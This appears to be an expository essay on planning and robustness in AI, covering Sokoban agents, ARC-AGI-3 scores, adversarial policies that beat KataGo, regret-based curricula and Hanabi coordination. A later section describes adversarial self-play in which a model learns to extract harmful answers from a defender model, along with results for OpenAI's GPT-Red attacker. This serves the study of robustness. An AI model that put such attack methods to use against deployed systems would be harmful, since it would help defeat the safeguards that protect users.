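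A network trained on 1,000 levels instead of 900,000 solved a smaller share of levels, even among those it had practised on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set gives the learner a natural curriculum, because it contains enough easy levels to prepare it for the harder ones. This result helps separate the effect of a curriculum from that of an adversary, since nobody chose levels to make the learner fail or adjusted them to its skill.

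### Planning with a learned model

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned a world model and used it to search before each move. It trained on Go and chess by self-play, but it played Atari video games alone and set a new record for average score across 57 of them. A few Atari games, such as Pong, contain a scripted opponent, but the script never adapts. An explicit world model isn't always an advantage, since Bush and colleagues note that DRC, which doesn't have one, outperforms MuZero at Sokoban.

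The Dreamer programs use a world model for practice instead of for search:

1. The model learns from experience to predict what will happen after each action.
2. The agent acts inside the model, starting from situations in the data.
3. Training makes actions more likely if the model predicts that they lead to reward.

Their best-known test is collecting a diamond in Minecraft, a game about mining and building. The player has to gather wood, make tools from it to mine stone and then iron, and make an iron pickaxe before digging for diamonds. DreamerV3, from 2023, was the first program to do this from scratch without human recordings. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned only from recorded play, without playing the game itself. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, though it succeeded in only a small share of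 attempts. It also did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that used 100 times as much data, and better than agents that only imitated the recordings.

The offline StarCraft II agents had trouble with this kind of learning because they couldn't try an overrated attack and find out that it fails. A world model can partly solve this problem by letting the learner try the action inside the model, provided the model predicts the result correctly. This should work better in Minecraft than in a contest, because stone behaves the same way however skilled the miner becomes, so old recordings remain a good guide. A model of an opponent goes out of date as soon as the opponent changes strategy.

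### Language models catch up with planners

In 2023 and 2024, several studies found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. One common test was to rearrange stacks of at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Sokoban, and checked every plan with a program. They also gave the models a second version of the problems, with random strings in place of all the meaningful names.

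| Solver | Problems solved | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results in the table already overturn the earlier conclusion. The classical planner still has advantages. It often finds a plan within seconds on one processor, while the language models need large clusters of processors. It also solved 22 of the 45 Sokoban problems, while Gemini solved 15.

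Recall of familiar puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini's high score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban, despite the scrambled names, but it never recognised the other four. With scrambled names, it solved seven fewer problems in total across each group of four.

Because the companies don't publish full training recipes, outsiders can't rule out that an adversary helped. DeepSeek-R1 is a better test because DeepSeek described its method, which was mainly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. R1 solved about two thirds as many problems as the best planner, so practice with checkable answers can give a language model considerable planning ability. Like the others, though, R1 had first learned from human text, which contains many contests.

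### Games without instructions

A planning problem that states its rules and goal leaves out much of what makes planning hard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player neither. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to work out what the actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Nothing changes between the player's moves. At least two people with no preparation fully solved each game.

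The score depends on efficiency as well as success:

level score = (actions a good human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25% for that level. Later levels have more weight, and unfinished levels score zero. A cap limits the credit for beating the human.

Scores rose within months:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
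|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score was the best at the benchmark's launch. The July score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and both September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, the 100% comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

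In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup preserves its reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to this second setup. That is a fair account of the gap, but the setup supplies memory, not a strategy for the games, so the model still had to plan. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human would score 63%, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model failed a third of the games.

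ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. In effect, it built a world model during the game. Zeng and colleagues had designed a system to make other models do this. The models write the rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan their moves. That system scored 99% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

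OpenAI may have trained its models on many similar games, which the benchmark's designers think inflates scores. That would weaken the claim that the models can plan in completely unfamiliar settings, but they still wouldn't need an opponent to practice on puzzle games.

### Would a brittle plan survive?

A serious objection to all of this evidence is that a stationary environment, one whose rules don't react to the learner, never penalizes a brittle plan. A Sokoban box stays where the player left it, so a plan with no margin for error earns as much reward as a robust one. The learner could rely on a shortcut that works in every training level but that a rival would quickly break. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the robustness of that model's world-building the key question and says we don't know the answer.

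A stationary environment penalizes self-defeating plans, so part of the objection is wrong. In Sokoban, one careless push carries a lasting penalty, and the network learned to wait before committing itself. Varied levels also penalize plans that work only in familiar situations. When Guez and colleagues tested DRC on levels with seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version of the network.

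There is also some evidence that planning agents can adapt to disturbances. Bush and colleagues show examples in which walls appear or vanish during a level and the network changes its route. In the 2024 study, when the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually found a better one. But experimenters chose these few disturbances, and none came from something that gained from the agent's failure.

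The same study tested the network on levels made of one long zigzag path. The network solved every size up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however much thinking time it was given. Training had never exposed this weakness because all the training levels were 10×10. An opponent that designed levels might have exposed it, but a script that kept lengthening the path would have too.

Guez and colleagues came closer to choosing levels against the learner. They built their hardest test set from levels that a trained network had failed ten times in a row, and a deeper version of DRC solved 80% of them. But they chose those levels for the earlier network's weaknesses, not those of the network they were testing. None of these experiments involved freezing a planner and then searching for the conditions in which it does worst, so they don't answer the part of the objection about deliberate attack.

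## Must a planner be attacked in training to withstand attack?

A plan can fail because of bad luck or because somebody looked for a way to break it. Practice on varied puzzles prepares a planner for some kinds of bad luck, but a plan can handle bad luck well and attack badly, or the reverse.

### Bad luck and sabotage

Let U(π, θ) be the score that plan π earns under conditions θ. A planner that cares about chance variation wants a high average, with θ drawn from some probability distribution. A planner that expects an attack wants the lowest score to be as high as possible:

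average objective: choose π to maximise E[U(π, θ)]

worst-case objective: choose π to maximise min over θ of U(π, θ)

Suppose a courier has to get parcels across a river. The courier can use a bridge, which is shut on 5% of days, or drive the long way round.

| Plan | Bridge open (95% of days) | Bridge shut (5%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Drive round | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

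The bridge is better on average, but if a rival can shut it whenever the courier plans to use it, a courier who chooses the bridge delivers nothing, and driving round is better. More experience of ordinary days won't teach the courier this, because it only makes the estimate of 95 more precise.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) took agents already trained by self-play on versions of Leduc poker and removed some of their legal actions, either at random or as chosen by an adversary. The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, so random disturbances may be a worse guide to deliberate ones in larger games. However, a real poker opponent can't remove a player's legal actions, so the experiment is more like sabotaging equipment than playing against a strong opponent.

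### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

Zero-sum self-play ought to produce worst-case robustness, since idealised versions of it converge to a Nash equilibrium. The best test of this is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained an attacker against it:

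1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays game after game against the frozen KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of copying it.
2. When the attacker looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run that network on any position but has no access to the numbers inside it.
3. A beginner would lose every game to the full program, so the attacker begins against an early version of KataGo. It moves on to stronger versions, and then to versions that search more, as its win rate rises.

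The first attacker found a way to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points, using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that forbids early passing, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack and took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

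Search did not solve the problem. The table shows how the attacker did against KataGo without the passing rule. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search before a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Still, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. KataGo's search uses its network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so the search probably has the same blind spot as the network.

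The attacker is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, another cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Its method is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

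### Why didn't self-play find the weakness?

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the empty points next to a group by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for most shapes, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so that the same points are counted twice. He estimates that large, vulnerable rings come up in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

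Self-play doesn't correct this blind spot, because the opponent shares it and so doesn't learn to build rings of stones. KataGo had trained against an adversary from the start and still lacked experience with opponents that play differently from itself.

The gap also appears without self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a conventional Go network only on a million games between strong humans. In a test based on 24 of the attacker's games, the attack succeeded against this network 70.4% of the time, so human records evidently lack the right examples too. The attack succeeded 23.9% of the time against a second network, which learned from the same games but included transformer layers that connect distant parts of the board. Part of the remedy may therefore be a learner that generalises better from the same data,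 although neither network faced an attacker that could adapt to it.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Once the attack was public, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won 0 of 50 games, even against a version using 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games against them when they used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when they used 100,000.

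Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this defence and two others. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly instead of building up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. They trained the transformer by self-play until it could play at top human level when using heavy search.

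| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Ring, by the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after the arms race | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
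| KataGo after the arms race | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the attackers' own account of the work.)

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the arms race, the new attacker won almost no games at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended program almost every time. But the new attacker still won 81% of games at 512 visits, which is already enough for superhuman play, and its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

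The defended KataGo networks learned to stop the versions of the ring attack they had trained on, but lost to the next one. The successful versions differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. To a human, these differences are minor, and every version is about equally easy to stop. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, exploits a separate weakness that training on ring positions couldn't have fixed.

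Learning to stop a known attack took little computation, but the attacking side of the arms race used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and that finding attacks with less computation would help. They also suggest training against a varied population, as AlphaStar's league did, or using methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium. The results in Go don't test either idea.

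### Robots and random mazes

A robot crossing a warehouse mostly has to cope with bad luck, and researchers have tried to prepare robots for it with and without an adversary. In domain randomisation (2017), which has no adversary, the simulator picks its settings at random and the robot learns to cope with the whole range. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (2017) trains a second agent to disturb the first, and the second agent gets more reward when the first gets less.

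An unrestrained adversary can make the task impossible. Suppose the courier's river sometimes floods so badly that neither route works. Both plans then have a minimum of 0, so the worst-case objective ranks them equally. An adversary that set the conditions could pick the flood every day, and the courier would learn nothing.

Regret gets round this. The regret of a plan under some conditions is the best score possible under those conditions minus the plan's own score:

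| Plan | Regret, bridge open | Regret, bridge shut | Regret, flood | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Drive round | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Nobody could have done better in the flood, so it causes no regret, and a teacher that selects scenarios with high regret will not choose it. A courier who minimises the largest possible regret takes the detour.

PAIRED, a method from 2020, applies this idea to training. A teacher builds levels, such as mazes, and is rewarded for the student's regret. Since the best possible score is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second student and estimates regret as the difference between the two students' scores. According to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), regret favours the simplest levels that the student can't yet solve, so the adversarial teacher also provides an adaptive curriculum.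 Instead of training a teacher, later methods generate random levels, estimate the regret on each, and replay the levels with the highest estimates. MAESTRO, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), extends the approach to two-player games by choosing the level and the opponent together.

### Regret in theory and in practice

In theory, if this contest between teacher and student reaches equilibrium, the student's largest regret will be as small as possible. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the replay methods come close to this in practice. Their main test was a simulation in which wheeled robots use laser range readings to steer around obstacles to a goal. With several robots at once, the leading regret-based methods did not outperform training on random levels.

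The regret estimates were at fault. Rutherford and colleagues compared them with the robot's actual success rates and found that they were poor at identifying levels the robot could solve only sometimes. One of the two standard estimates even tended to be higher on levels with higher success rates. As a result, the robot spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

Their replacement is simple. Let p be the robot's success rate on a level. The method scores each level by its learnability:

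learnability = p × (1 − p)

This score is a quarter of the variance of win-or-lose results in self-play, so it also peaks when the robot succeeds half the time. By default, the method tests the robot on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on a mixture of those and new random levels. The curriculum is adaptive but has no adversary, because nothing in it is rewarded when the robot fails, and a level that always defeats the robot scores 0.

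To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues tested each robot on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on the small percentage where it did worst, because some levels look hard only through bad luck in the first run. In the single-robot version, all the methods had similar averages over the full set, but the robots trained on learnable levels did better on their worst levels. Training on learnable levels also produced the best worst-case results on a standard set of mazes.

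Training on regret worked well when regret could be estimated closely. Rutherford and colleagues gave the single-robot learner only solvable levels, so its failure rate closely approximated true regret, and the result matched their own method. When they used the failure rate without screening out impossible levels, the learner did badly, because it can't learn anything from levels that no strategy can solve.

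These results show that a learner can become more robust to unlucky conditions without an adversary, but not that it would withstand sabotage. The worst 1% of randomly generated levels still arise by chance. A designer searching for one particular robot's weakness might build a level that random generation would almost never produce, like the dangerous rings in Go.

More recent papers use different measures. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agree that the older regret estimates miss challenging levels, but they keep regret and propose a better way to estimate it. Combined with a generator that gets more frequent feedback, their estimate outperformed existing methods, particularly in larger environments.

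*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses regret to train language models. One model writes small training environments as computer programs and learns to solve them. It also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward for designing the environment is its score with the hint minus its score without it. If it succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the design reward is 0.5. The reward is 0 if the environment is impossible or if the model masters it without the hint.

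With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best method that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. The fixed-environment method lacked both the adversary and the rising difficulty, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A fairer comparison replaced the regret reward with a running estimate of how much the solver could learn, and the regret reward still did better. This is some evidence that a restrained adversary helps a solver learn. But the benchmarks measure average performance on ordinary problems, so they don't show whether the solver became any harder to attack.

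### Language models that train against an attacker

Every day, some users attack language models by trying to get harmful answers out of them. Developers usually collect attacks that have worked and train the model to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the attacks change during training. One model plays both attacker and defender, and a separate model judges the result. The attacker scores if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

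They prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender would answer every prompt safely, as the judge defines "safe". In their proof, the defender can always earn 0 with a flat refusal, so at equilibrium it can't do worse than 0 on any prompt. Real training isn't guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

Across four models that already had standard safety training, the method improved scores for refusing harmful requests by an average of 33% to 45% relative to each model's starting score. The most useful comparison is with the same kind of training on a fixed set of attacks, which the table shows for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The middle column gives the success rate of hostile prompts from one benchmark, and the last gives a measure of the model's ordinary chat quality.

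| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.2% | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 22.5 |
| Learning attacker | 27.2% | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, plus examples of good chat | 50.5% | 35.5 |
| Learning attacker, plus examples of good chat | 37.2% | 38.1 |

Training against a learning attacker produced a much more robust model on this benchmark, with or without the chat examples. But on another set of hostile prompts, the two versions with chat examples were practically tied at about 10.5%.

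Training without the chat examples badly damaged the model's conversation, but the adversary probably wasn't the cause, because training on fixed attacks did almost as much damage. Both models also learned to write out private reasoning before answering. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues left that out and kept the learning attacker, chat quality stayed at 37.7. Even with the full method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost about 13% of its chat score and complied with slightly fewer harmless requests on one of two tests.

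The trained models were still easy to attack. An automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 66% of the time, down only from 76%. The defender and attacker had improved together in a game that used single prompts, which didn't include the multi-turn pressure this stronger attacker applied.

OpenAI has tried the approach on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as the company uses on reinforcement learning for a production model. In smaller controlled runs, defenders improved faster and ended up more robust when the attacker learned alongside them than when it was frozen, even if the frozen attacker could test and refine each attack before submitting it.

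An attacker that trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the final attacker trained against many defenders with different weaknesses. AlphaStar's league also used a varied population, but its varied players were the attackers.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the attacker's output. In a test based on an earlier public competition, GPT-Red then succeeded in under 4% of attempts against the new model, and none of the human attacks from that competition worked. GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of the time on attacks and scenarios kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

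The 4% deserves some caution because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models. GPT-Red could still adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test. In Go, KataGo also looked secure against the attacker it had been trained to resist, but it failed when researchers froze it and trained an attacker against the new version. Until somebody does the same to GPT-5.6, the low figure is good evidence about known kinds of attack and weaker evidence about new ones.

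### Necessary, sufficient, or neither?

Adversarial training isn't strictly necessary. A calculation can find unbeatable play in a small game, and a hand-written rule was enough to stop KataGo from passing too early. Human amateurs can beat the ring attacker without training against it. They learned Go by playing opponents, but nobody designed those opponents to exploit them. A learner who understands well enough when a group of stones is safe doesn't need to see every attack.

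Today's neural networks seem to lack that kind of grasp. For them, the weaker claim that training against a learning attacker is the most effective known way to resist deliberate attack is plausible. The language-model experiments support it, since learning attackers produced more robust defenders than fixed attackers did. But the experiments don't include a defender trained on equally varied, non-adversarial data, so it is uncertain how much the adversary contributed. The navigation results suggest that training on well-chosen random levels can be enough when the threat is bad luck rather than attack.

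An adversary is most valuable for finding the weakness. Once people knew about the rings, they could write the training positions by hand. KataGo had been public for years and many professionals had used it to study, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the rings until a program searched for ways to beat it.

Adversarial training hasn't been sufficient because it covers only what the training opponent tries. An opponent that is a copy of the learner misses the same things the learner does. A specialised attacker finds more, but the learner tends to develop a defence against the particular attack without correcting the underlying error it exploits. Once training stops, the defender no longer changes, while new attackers can train against it indefinitely. The guarantees from game theory apply at equilibrium, which nine rounds of an arms race in Go did not come close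 to reaching.

More rounds of adversarial training might still help, at least by increasing the computation an attack requires. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate against the defended KataGo than against the original, and they think enough training could make a successful attack impractical. How much training is enough depends on whether the computation needed to attack grows faster than the computation needed to defend, which nobody has measured over more than a few rounds.

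## Can cooperation alone teach agents to infer what others know?

We often try to work out what people on our side are thinking. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs, for example, each have to keep track of what the other can see. If practice with partners is enough to teach this, at least some of theory of mind doesn't need an adversary. Researchers usually test this idea with the cooperative card game Hanabi.

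### One hint in Hanabi

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack for each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for every card it places, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can:

- Play a card. If it isn't the next one its colour needs, the team loses one of its three lives.
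- Discard a card, which gives the team back a hint token.
- Spend one of the team's eight hint tokens to tell another player about a colour or a number. The hint must point out every matching card in that player's hand.

Some researchers give 0 to a team that loses all its lives, while others let it keep its points, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

Suppose Ann and Ben are playing. The green stack has reached 2, and nobody has discarded a green card. Ben holds one green card, a 3, and Ann holds none. Ann points to Ben's card and tells him it is green.

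Taken literally, the hint leaves eight cards it could be: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 3 is playable, so the chance of success is 2/8, or 25%, and Ben would be foolish to play it. But Ann could have given a different hint. Suppose Ben thinks she would give this one 90% of the time if the card were playable and 10% of the time if it weren't. Then, by Bayes' rule:

P(playable | hint) = (0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.75

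Ann's choice of this hint has raised Ben's confidence from 25% to 75%. This inference requires a belief about a belief. Ann knows that the card is a 3 and that Ben doesn't know this, and she has to predict what he will believe once he hears "green". Ben has to judge what she expected him to believe. Players also use hints to stop a partner from discarding a valuable card. If Ann points out a green 5 for that reason and Ben takes the hint as a request to play it, the team loses a life and the card.

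### How self-play produces private codes

Programs built for Hanabi have come close to a perfect score, but they were playing with copies of themselves. One from 2019 averaged 24.61 in two-player games, according to *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025).

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method. Each agent scored about 24 on average when paired with a copy of itself. In cross-play, where the agents were paired with one another, the average fell to 2.52.

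A shared score rewards two copies of an agent for any code they both use. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. Hinting "red" would work equally well, so each training run settles on one or the other by chance. Once both copies use a code, it is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second".

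### Other-play removes arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking. If they pick the same lever, they both get its reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because two copies of an agent can agree on it and get 1. But two separately trained agents will agree only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They should both pick the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out.

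Self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when they play together. Other-play instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random renaming of things that are interchangeable in the game. In Hanabi, those are the colours:

1. Before each training game, the program draws a random renaming of the colours for each player. As *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes, there are 120 ways to rearrange five colours.
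2. When one player hints "blue", the other may see a hint about "red". The cards change names too, so the hint is still true.
3. A code like "blue means play your leftmost card" now works only when both players have the same name for that colour, which happens one time in five. Training therefore drops it.
4. A rule that treats all the colours alike still works, so training can keep it.

Hu and colleagues combined this with an extra task in which each agent predicts whether its own cards are playable, safe to discard or unknown.

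| Training | Score with its own copy | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task helped even more than other-play, probably because it encourages agents to rely on what they know about their cards. The agents also had four different network designs, which made the collapse worse. An older self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point.

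That older self-play agent still did badly with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with it and one with an other-play agent. Teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games, while teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45%. So a good score with similar agents doesn't guarantee a good score with humans.

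Other-play also leaves some codes intact. One agent learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are named. Someone also has to specify which features of the game are interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these features in a new game is computationally hard. They instead train a series of agents, each at a higher level, that learn to play well with the agent one level below. Training all the levels at the same time gave competitive results with unfamiliar partners. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps other-play but learns which features are interchangeable, including some that go beyond swapping names.

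### Off-belief learning starts from literal meaning

Off-belief learning instead controls how much an agent infers from its partner's moves. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light, which loses no points, or remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which loses 5.

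Agents trained by self-play use the light. With their own copy they always score 10, but in cross-play they score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest, because "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier and score 5 with everyone. The method works like this:

1. Start with a simple policy that everybody can know in advance, such as choosing moves at random.
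2. At each turn, the learner works out what the hidden cards could be as if that simple policy had made all the past moves. A random player's hint contains only its literal meaning, so Ben's green card stays at 25%.
3. The learner chooses its move on the assumption that everyone will play sensibly from now on, using the policy it is currently learning.
4. Once training is finished, the result is level 1. To train level 2, repeat the process with level 1 in place of the random policy. A hint now also shows what a level 1 player would have had a reason to point out.

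In theory, each starting policy leads to exactly one result, so agents trained separately from the same starting policy should end up playing alike. In the experiments, they nearly did.

| Agent | With its own copy | Cross-play | With a bot that imitates humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
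| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

(The self-play agents are the ones from 2020, which have different network designs.)

The level 1 agent interprets every hint literally and still scores almost 21 out of 25, so a high Hanabi score is weak evidence that an agent can read intentions. The level 1 agent does need part of theory of mind, because it must know what its partner doesn't know to give useful hints. At level 2, agents begin to draw inferences from their partner's choices, which adds about 2.5 points whether they play with a copy of themselves or with the bot that imitates humans.

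### Do these agents work with people?

Dizdarević and colleagues built stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They trained networks to imitate the play in more than 100,000 two-player games from an online Hanabi community, then had the networks practise with copies of themselves, with a penalty for departing from human play.

The second stage mattered because networks trained only by imitation played unreliably. When playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games. After the second stage, the networks scored zero in fewer than 1% of games. Imitation had not prepared them for situations outside the play they copied, and practicing with a partner supplied much of that missing experience. The partner was not an adversary, since it lost points whenever the learner did.

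The next table shows how other agents did with the two-player stand-ins. A team that loses all its lives gets 0 here.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Trained as the partner of a human-imitating bot | 19.41 |
| Trained with 144 self-play partners | 14.01 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the community's conventions | 9.91 |
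| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |
| Imitation of a small set of human games | 2.12 |
| The stand-ins with one another | 22.76 |

The off-belief agent had never seen a human game, yet it came within two points of the stand-ins' score when they played with each other. Agents trained with enough human data can do slightly better. One trained to partner a bot that imitated the full collection of human games scored 22.59. The stand-ins are imperfect models of people, and their top-ranked move matched the human's only 63% of the time, although several moves are often reasonable.

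In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents trained with the help of human data played with a wide range of people who didn't know which partners were AI. Both agents did better with these players than human experts with over 500 hours of experience did. The experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts, though there were few games in each group. Experts, too, seem to depend partly on conventions they share with their usual partners.

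The same problem occurs in Overcooked, a cooking video game with no hidden cards. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen have to fetch ingredients, make soup and keep out of each other's way. In 2019, researchers found that agents trained by self-play worked well with copies of themselves but much less well with people, and that training with a model of human play helped. Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, trains an agent with many self-play partners, including weaker versions saved earlier in their training. It uses no human data, and its agents worked better with people than ordinary self-play agents did.

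The same method produced the agent in the Hanabi table that trained with 144 partners. It scored about four points higher than plain self-play but far lower than off-belief learning. Dizdarević and colleagues had the resources for only one training run, so its exact score is uncertain. A likely reason for the gap is that a Hanabi partner can have a strange code as well as strange habits, and learning 144 strange codes doesn't teach the agent the code that people use.

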